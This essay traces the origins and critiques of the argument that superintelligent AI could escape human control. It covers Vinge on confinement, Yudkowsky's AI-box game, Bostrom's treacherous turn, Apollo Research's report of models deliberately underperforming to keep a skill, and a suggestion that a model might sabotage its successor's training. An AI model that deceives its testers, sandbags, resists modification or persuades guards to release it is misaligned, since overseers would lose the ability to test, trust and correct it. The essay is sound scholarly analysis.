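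Drexler, the nanotechnologist, had proposed in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that people physically confine superhuman machines or bind them with rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a guard took a minute to read a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

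The numbers are less decisive than they look, because more time to think does not give a confined machine more information, and 2,700 years of reasoning from the same few facts might add little. The guards also control the electricity, so they can slow the machine down or switch it off between questions. Vinge's argument about rules is better, and it applies to confinement too. A machine under strict enough rules to be safe would be clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. Guards could avoid any danger from the machine's answers by never acting on them, but then they would have no reason to build it.

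Yudkowsky used a game to test whether a confined AI could persuade its guard to release it. He played the AI, another person played the guard, and they talked by text. In 2002, two people who had been sure that they would keep the AI confined let it out. He later played three games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He has kept the conversations secret, so others cannot judge how he won. A volunteer in a game also risks much less than a real guard. Still, the games are some evidence against the view that it is inconceivable for anyone to let the AI out.

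Bostrom's "treacherous turn" explains why testing a machine might not help. A machine with bad goals that understands its situation has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would otherwise change it or shut it down. When it becomes strong enough to win, it stops cooperating. The idea is older than Bostrom's 2014 book. In 2003 Yudkowsky described a machine that hid its intentions, the 2010 summary has machines that imitate benevolence, and Bostrom's 2012 paper has the "sinister turn". In the book, Bostrom imagined a future in which, for years, every increase in intelligence made machines safer. Cleverer driverless cars crash less often, for example. People would learn that smarter machines are safer, and this would hold until a machine with bad goals became strong enough to win.

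How much a test proves depends on how well a hostile machine can pretend to be trustworthy. Suppose half of all machines are trustworthy and half are hostile but try to hide it, and a machine passes 20 tests. If hostile machines pretend perfectly, the chance that this one is hostile is still 50 per cent. If each test has a one in ten chance of exposing a hostile machine, only about 12 per cent of hostile machines pass all 20, and the chance that this one is hostile falls to about 11 per cent. The treacherous turn therefore requires a machine that becomes good at deceiving people before anyone catches it in a failed attempt. Fast progress makes this more likely, because fewer machines are built that try to deceive people and fail.

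Recent models show early signs of the ability. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, told several models that if they scored high on an arithmetic test, the developers would remove their arithmetic skill. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. This supports Bostrom's claim that a machine that understands a test may change its behaviour. It also supports his critics, because the models underperformed even though they could not have escaped detection, and the researchers could read their plans in their written reasoning.

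With the fifth premise in place, the descent of the whole argument looks roughly like this.

| Premise | Early version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can rise quickly | Good, 1966: machines design better machines | *Superintelligence*, 2014: effort divided by recalcitrance |
| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Bostrom, 2003: the paperclip maker | Bostrom, 2012: the orthogonality thesis |
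| Good goals are hard to specify | Yudkowsky, 2001: programmers will make mistakes about ethics | Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012: simple moral theories fail when a machine enforces them exactly |
| Almost any goal gives reasons to gain resources and resist interference | Omohundro, 2008: the basic AI drives | Bostrom, 2012: instrumental convergence |
| People could not correct the result | Vinge, 1993: a fast mind outwits its guards | *Superintelligence*, 2014: decisive advantage and treacherous turn |

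The later versions of these arguments are mostly more careful than the early ones, and they claim less. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Bostrom's ratio allows for slow growth. The orthogonality thesis is only about which machines are possible, while the paperclip story describes what one machine does.

### What dropped out

Vinge had listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and thought it easier to amplify human minds than to build new ones. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI would probably come first. He reasoned that a computer simulating a brain in every detail would need much more power than the brain, and that anyone able to upgrade the copy would have to understand how intelligence works. He compared upgrading it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the 747. This is a good argument against plans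 for copying brains, but a weaker one against Vinge's teams of people and computers, which need no new understanding of the brain. *Superintelligence* reviews the other routes, but its chapter on the default outcome is about a single artificial agent.

Competition among many machines also became a minor part of the argument. The 2010 summary cites Bostrom's paper on evolution to explain how one kind of machine might come to value reproduction above everything else, and as an example of how researchers might model the risks. His 2014 book has a later chapter on worlds with many powerful machines, where wages and living standards could collapse much as Moravec had feared, but the book's main argument does not use this scenario.

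Only a trace of the earlier approval of machines succeeding humans remained in the writing of this period. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that "We probably are to intelligence what the first replicator was to biology", a comparison that Moravec could have made. He would have concluded that people should be proud of what came next, but they concluded that people should take great care over the values of the first self-improving machine, because later civilizations might inherit those values.

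Hope for a provably benevolent machine lasted longer. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers could already prove that the design of a chip with 155 million transistors was correct. A person guides the proof and a computer checks each step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He thought an AI might check changes to its own code in this way. The checks would need to be very reliable. If a machine makes a million changes to itself, and each has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goal, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

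The 2010 summary limited the hope to guarantees about what a machine is trying to do. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it will beat the world champion. Such guarantees require a program in which engineers can find the goal. Modern AI models consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and they contain no explicit goal that anyone could prove things about. In January 2024, the institute, by then called MIRI, announced that its technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on persuading policymakers and the public.

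### Goertzel and the Scary Idea

Ben Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, criticized its reasoning in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea in the title was that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that this might happen but thought nobody had shown it to be likely. He also complained that he could not find the full argument written down.

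Goertzel reconstructed the argument himself and objected to each step. He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people, but argued that engineers don't pick minds at random. He doubted that human values were so fragile that a roughly human set would soon turn into something terrible. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible but saw no good way to estimate its odds. He thought a proof of safety was probably unattainable, and preferred to build early, childlike AI systems, study them and develop a theory of their ethics from their behavior.

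The institute had an answer to the objection about random minds. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes the task as choosing one particular design, and uses the map of minds only to show how many wrong choices there are. But the argument then depends entirely on the third premise, which must establish that competent builders trying to make a kind machine would still fail. The size of the map doesn't establish this, since darts players can hit a small target on a large wall by aiming. Goertzel's remedy also has a weakness, because the treacherous turn is a reason to distrust what childlike systems do. The remedy works only if the systems are too simple to deceive anyone, or if the lessons carry over to cleverer ones.

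His complaint about missing arguments was fair in 2010, when the institute's latest summary contained no defence of the second premise. The papers of 2012 and Bostrom's book answered much of it, but not his distinction between possible and likely. A 2016 post at Econlib raised the same difficulty with a different argument. It argued that dangerous AI was plausible, mainly because governments would build it on purpose, but no more frightening than the dangerous governments that already exist. Yudkowsky agreed in a comment on the post that mere possibility means nothing and "only probabilities matter". He could add that governments, unlike the machine in his argument, consist of people and need the cooperation of others, though that difference depends on the fifth premise.

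### How five probabilities combine

If the five premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.33 when each has a probability of 0.8, and 0.08 when each has a probability of 0.6. Long arguments often look weak for this reason.

The premises may instead have a common cause. Suppose there is a two in three chance that advanced AI systems will plan single-mindedly towards distant goals. If they do, each premise has a probability of 0.95, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.5. Averaged over both cases, every premise still has a probability of 0.8. The probability of all five is

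2/3 × 0.95⁵ + 1/3 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.52 + 0.01 = 0.53.

| How the premises are related | Each premise | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever one fails, the other four hold | 0.8 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Common cause, as above | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| All hold or fail together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The same five estimates are thus compatible with any risk from zero to 80 per cent. Some connections in the divergence argument raise the total risk, since fast progress and a machine that resists interference both make correction harder. Other connections may lower it. For example, the kind of AI that improves fastest might learn from human writing, and so might also best understand what its builders meant.

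Yudkowsky has criticised this method as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent; Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky held that people who list many stages tend to forget that each success makes the next more likely, avoid probabilities close to 1, and overlook other ways of reaching the same result. The last point matters here because people would not necessarily be safe if a premise were false. If progress were slow, for example, Moravec's robot firms could still price people out of existence. But that would be a different argument, and its premises would need their own evidence.

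### Drexler's services

Drexler returned to the subject in 2019 with *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report for Bostrom's institute. He accepted that AI might soon speed up its own development, but denied that this required a single machine that improves itself. Research consists of many tasks, such as proposing a design, writing code, training a model and testing it, and a separate system can do each one. Together these systems could speed up AI development, including the development of new services, although none pursues a goal of its own in the wider world.

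In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, a city that wanted a new railway might ask one system for several designs, others to look for faults in them, and another to estimate the costs, and people would then choose a design. Each system would have a limited task, budget and time, and would stop when it was finished. The systems could be far better than people at their tasks, but none would have a reason to acquire the world's steel. Drexler also expected that systems with different training and tasks would find it difficult to conspire, so people could use some to check others. His model is compatible with the first premise, but it doesn't include the single agent that the fourth and fifth premises require.

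Critics answered that people will want agents anyway. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. Suppose a machine can do each of a job's hundred steps in six seconds. Alone, it finishes in ten minutes, but if a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, the job takes about seventeen hours. Vinge had made the same argument from competition against Drexler's first proposal. Others, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, expected general agents to outperform collections of services at long and open-ended work.

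Events have partly supported both sides. Companies sell agents that carry out long computer tasks with few approvals, as Branwen expected, and these agents run on a few very general models rather than the many specialised ones Drexler's description suggests. But the usual agent works on a job a person has set and stops when it has finished, which is closer to a service than to a machine with one permanent goal for the world. Drexler showed that very capable AI need not take the form the divergence argument assumes, but he could not show that nobody would build it in that form. If the argument's first-mover premise is right, a single such machine would be enough for the argument to hold.

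### The restatement of 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares changed the third premise most. In 2004 and 2012, the difficulty was to say what people want in a form that a machine could use. In their book, even builders who know exactly what they want cannot put it into the machine, because they grow AI systems through training instead of designing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who love sweetness for its own sake and invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A trained machine might likewise come to want strange things that only happened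 to go with good performance in training. The 2008 chapter had already described this technical failure, and the book makes it central to the argument. The comparison is suggestive, but developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, and they can inspect and retrain a model many times.

The first premise has become less prominent. The book's argument doesn't require a machine to become superintelligent within hours, as long as it eventually becomes much more capable than people. On the fifth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Researchers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first attempt. They compare the problem with space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, with nuclear reactors, where trouble can grow faster than operators can react, and with computer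 security, where an intelligent opponent looks for flaws.

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in a review there that the claim that humanity gets only one chance depends on a sudden jump in AI capability, which the book no longer emphasises. If progress is gradual, people will have many intermediate systems to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some machine will be the first able to defeat humanity, however gradual the progress. That is true, but the speed of progress determines how much that machine differs from the last one people could safely study.

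The book also states its conclusion with much more confidence than the texts of 2008 to 2014 did. If its five premises are independent, each needs a probability of about 99 per cent for the conclusion to reach 95 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the premises are not independent, and that a machine could bring about the same end in many ways. Goertzel's question of 2010 applies more strongly to them than to Bostrom, who phrased his conclusion as a question.

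They propose a new remedy, an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with limits on how many advanced AI chips anyone may own without supervision. They also suggest making people more intelligent, who could solve the problem later. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that AI would outpace human enhancement, and that halting a technology usually required everyone to agree, which was impossible. He now wants a halt because he no longer expects any group to build the first superintelligence safely.

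## Whether origins in futurism count against the argument

Many critics of the divergence argument focus more on the origins of its premises than on the premises themselves. Most of the people who developed it were futurists, several of them hoped to live forever, and Vinge wrote science fiction. Critics have made three charges based on this background: that the argument retells a religious story in technical language, that it descends from eugenics, and that it offers science fiction in place of evidence.

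### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI". In essays from 2006 onwards and a 2010 book, he compared their writings with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises the shared structure in four parts. The last column of the table adds the divergence argument for comparison.

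| Element | Religious texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Divergence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed realms | Earth and heaven | Body and mind, biology and machine | No counterpart |
| Discontent with the present | Suffering of the faithful | Slow learning and death | No counterpart |
| A new world | God's perfect kingdom | Computation spreading through the universe | Whatever suits the machine's goal |
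| Transformed people | Resurrection in glorious bodies | Minds uploaded into machines | No survivors, or none in control |

Geraci also found a shared two-stage history. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world's final destruction. In Moravec's account, robots give people a long, comfortable retirement before machines replace biological life.

The comparison with religion fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but it doesn't settle whether their predictions are true. Geraci and Robinson hold that engineers who promise immortal minds in machines are doing religious work, which could be true whether or not anyone ever uploads a mind. The divergence argument fits the pattern much less well. Some of its supporters expect something close to paradise if builders get the machine's goals right, but none of the five premises depends on that hope. Its conclusion involves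 an end to the human world, but so do warnings about nuclear war, and few people would dismiss those for resembling the Book of Revelation.

### The line from eugenics

Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the symposium, objected that Geraci had overlooked race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a similar concern central to a 2024 paper. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists, extropians, singularitarians and cosmists look forward to technology that transforms humanity or the universe. Rationalists belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

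Gebru and Torres's paper draws on the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Early eugenicists tried to change populations over generations by influencing who had children. From the 1990s, a second wave of eugenicists hoped to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, which eugenicists such as the biologist Julian Huxley had helped to develop. In a 2023 conversation published by Truthdig, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru called the link from eugenics to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "direct". Torres cited Bostrom as an example of the overlap between the movements because he was a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement and helped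 to found longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, argues that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. It also argues that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility.

Critics have found some evidence of such attitudes among people who developed the argument. In a 1996 message to the Extropians list, Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, but Grba (*Insidious Imaginaries*, 2025) objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Grba also notes that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the old fear that less intelligent people will have more children. In that paper, Bostrom gave reasons not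 to worry much about this, including the rise in IQ scores over the previous century.

The influence of transhumanism is clearest in Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Grba objects that, under this definition, a fair and sustainable society would count as a failure if its technology stopped advancing. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't weaken the five premises, because someone who rejects the transhumanist ideal can still object to a machine that kills everyone.

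A background in futurism also doesn't explain why people accept the argument, because people who share that background reach opposite conclusions about the danger. Torres observed in the 2023 conversation that "accelerationists", who want AGI quickly, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky have much the same vision of a good future but differ over how likely AGI is to kill everybody.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice the assumptions both parties share about voting and free speech, but their politics still differ. Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the seven sets of beliefs as holding all of them, and argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more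 than people who don't, whatever their philosophy.

One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on the history of these ideas. In an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do any task, as they can a system built for a specific use. Defenders of the divergence argument would largely agree, and the treacherous turn gives them a further reason to distrust tests. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

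### Science fiction and speculation

In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Adam Becker (2025) argues that there is no good evidence for a future of space settlements, near-immortality and superintelligent servants, and that these visions are really about the power of a few billionaires. According to the podcast Keen On America, he also considers the fear of superintelligent AI a science-fiction fantasy rather than a reasoned scientific argument. Karpf, in *Book Review*, praises him for documenting how Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others both help the billionaires and receive their support.

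Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, adds that talk of extinction serves AI companies, which can argue that only a few careful firms should be allowed to build AGI. That motive is a good reason to check the companies' claims. It may also help explain how far the argument later spread, but it cannot explain where the argument came from, since Yudkowsky's institute had very little money when he worked out most of his ideas.

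Grba mainly argues that nobody can forecast these things. Researchers have no definition of intelligence precise enough to measure how close machines are to surpassing people. A singularity would happen only once, so forecasters have no earlier cases to learn from. Even the best forecasters do no better than chance three to five years ahead. Grba concludes that such speculation cannot legitimately guide policy.

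These difficulties are real, but they apply equally to optimistic forecasts. A danger may be large even if nobody can estimate it. Grba also misreads the fourth premise when he says there is no reason to think that a program with a set goal would adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose". Omohundro and Bostrom claimed only that power would be useful for almost any ultimate purpose.

### Where an idea comes from

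Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A critic could fairly have objected that Szilard had no evidence it would work, but Wells's novel was no reason to think it wouldn't. Physicists settled the question in 1939 by measuring how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. They found that it releases more than two, enough to keep a reaction going.

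Defenders of the divergence argument also reply that Turing and Good, who worked in computing and statistics, had stated parts of it before the transhumanist movement existed. This shows that the ideas do not depend on the movement, but an idea's origins, respectable or not, do not prove whether it is true. Geraci and Robinson note that Good himself advised his readers to take science fiction seriously. Grba reports that the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s and rejected it.

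Another reply is that several authors reached their conclusions against their own hopes, which makes their belief stronger evidence. Suppose an enthusiast would come to believe a claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. Learning of his belief should multiply the odds in the claim's favour by only 1.5. Someone who hoped the claim was false might come to believe it 50 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent if it were false, so learning of her belief should multiply the odds by 10.

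Yudkowsky's change of mind is evidence of this stronger sort, but only for the second premise, because he remained an enthusiast on the question of speed. Not all such changes of mind have gone in his direction, since Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before deciding that it was harmful.

### When origins do matter

A reader can check some steps of the argument without knowing who wrote them, such as Omohundro's point that a robot plays no chess after someone switches it off. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump in intelligence was likely but admitted that he could not calculate the probability, so a reader who accepts his view is trusting his judgement. His background and the record of similar forecasts then become relevant. Good, for example, was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

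Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are mostly of this kind. They think people disagree less about the machines than about how technology has changed the world and will change it in future. That was a fair description of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. It is becoming less accurate for disputes about the first premise, now that economists can begin to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

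Origins also matter when people treat the number of researchers who hold a view as evidence for it. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 10 per cent, and one researcher's endorsement should triple the odds. If five researchers reach the same view independently, the probability rises to 96 per cent, but it rises only to 25 per cent if four of them learned the view from the fifth and added nothing of their own.

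The texts that combined the premises between 2008 and 2014 came mainly from two institutes whose members edited, thanked and cited one another, so their agreement is closer to the second case. Grba, drawing on earlier critics, adds that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries. People with similar backgrounds are more likely to overlook the same things, though this doesn't refute the scholars' claims.

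A 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues provides a somewhat more independent check. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed gave a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. That is too high to support Becker's description of the fear as fantasy and far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. But many of the researchers had probably met the argument through the two institutes. The critics are not fully independent of one another either, since Grba relies on Torres for much of the case about eugenics.

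Finally, people who learn an argument from one another may inherit its assumptions without noticing that anyone chose them. Brennan concedes that this happens easily in Silicon Valley. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that the book leaves important premises unstated and undefended, although the reviewer could not say they were wrong. Two assumptions from the early writings deserve particular attention: that the danger comes from one self-improving machine, and that this machine has a fixed utility function.

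### One machine that improves itself

Today's leading AI models do not work like Yudkowsky's seed AI. A company trains a model for months on thousands of chips, then runs many copies of it for different users. The copies do not normally retrain themselves as they work. They help people develop their successors, but each successor is a new model.

This difference affects the machine's motives. By Omohundro's reasoning, a seed AI has good reason to improve itself because it expects to keep its goals. A model that helps to train its successor can't count on that, because the new model may have different goals. If the old model cared about its goals, it might do poor work on purpose or try to influence the training. People can also examine each new model before they give it more power, which they could not do with a seed AI that rewrote itself overnight.

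The early assumption of a single AI that improves itself, a "seed AI", is still partly right. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may pursue the same goals without bargaining, and a million of them could act much like a single agent. If companies hand over more AI research to such copies, the research process as a whole will come to resemble a seed AI more closely than any one model does.

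### A goal that never changes

Omohundro took the fixed utility function from economics. A language model has no such function written into it, and its aims depend on what it learned in training and on the instructions people give it.

Something like a utility function may develop anyway. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of numbers that would predict the choices. This worked better for larger models, which also made fewer circular choices of the kind that cost Omohundro's traveller his money. This gives some support to Omohundro's prediction that machines would become more consistent, although he expected them to do so by repairing themselves, and these models became more consistent through training.

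But other researchers have found that a model's answers to such questions can change with the wording or layout. Choosing between two descriptions is also much easier than working for years to bring one of them about. Above all, consistent preferences need not be permanent, and developers change their models' preferences whenever they retrain them. Current models therefore fit the assumption of consistency better than the assumption of permanence, on which the divergence argument relies heavily. An agent that takes a new goal from each task has little reason to defend the old one, though this would change if companies built agents with goals that lasted for years.

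Early writers also expected a machine's goals to come from its programmers. A language model learns partly from its training text, which includes decades of stories and essays about hostile machines. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI behaved worse in tests, while extra examples of well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is in the most capable models, which go through much more training after this initial stage.
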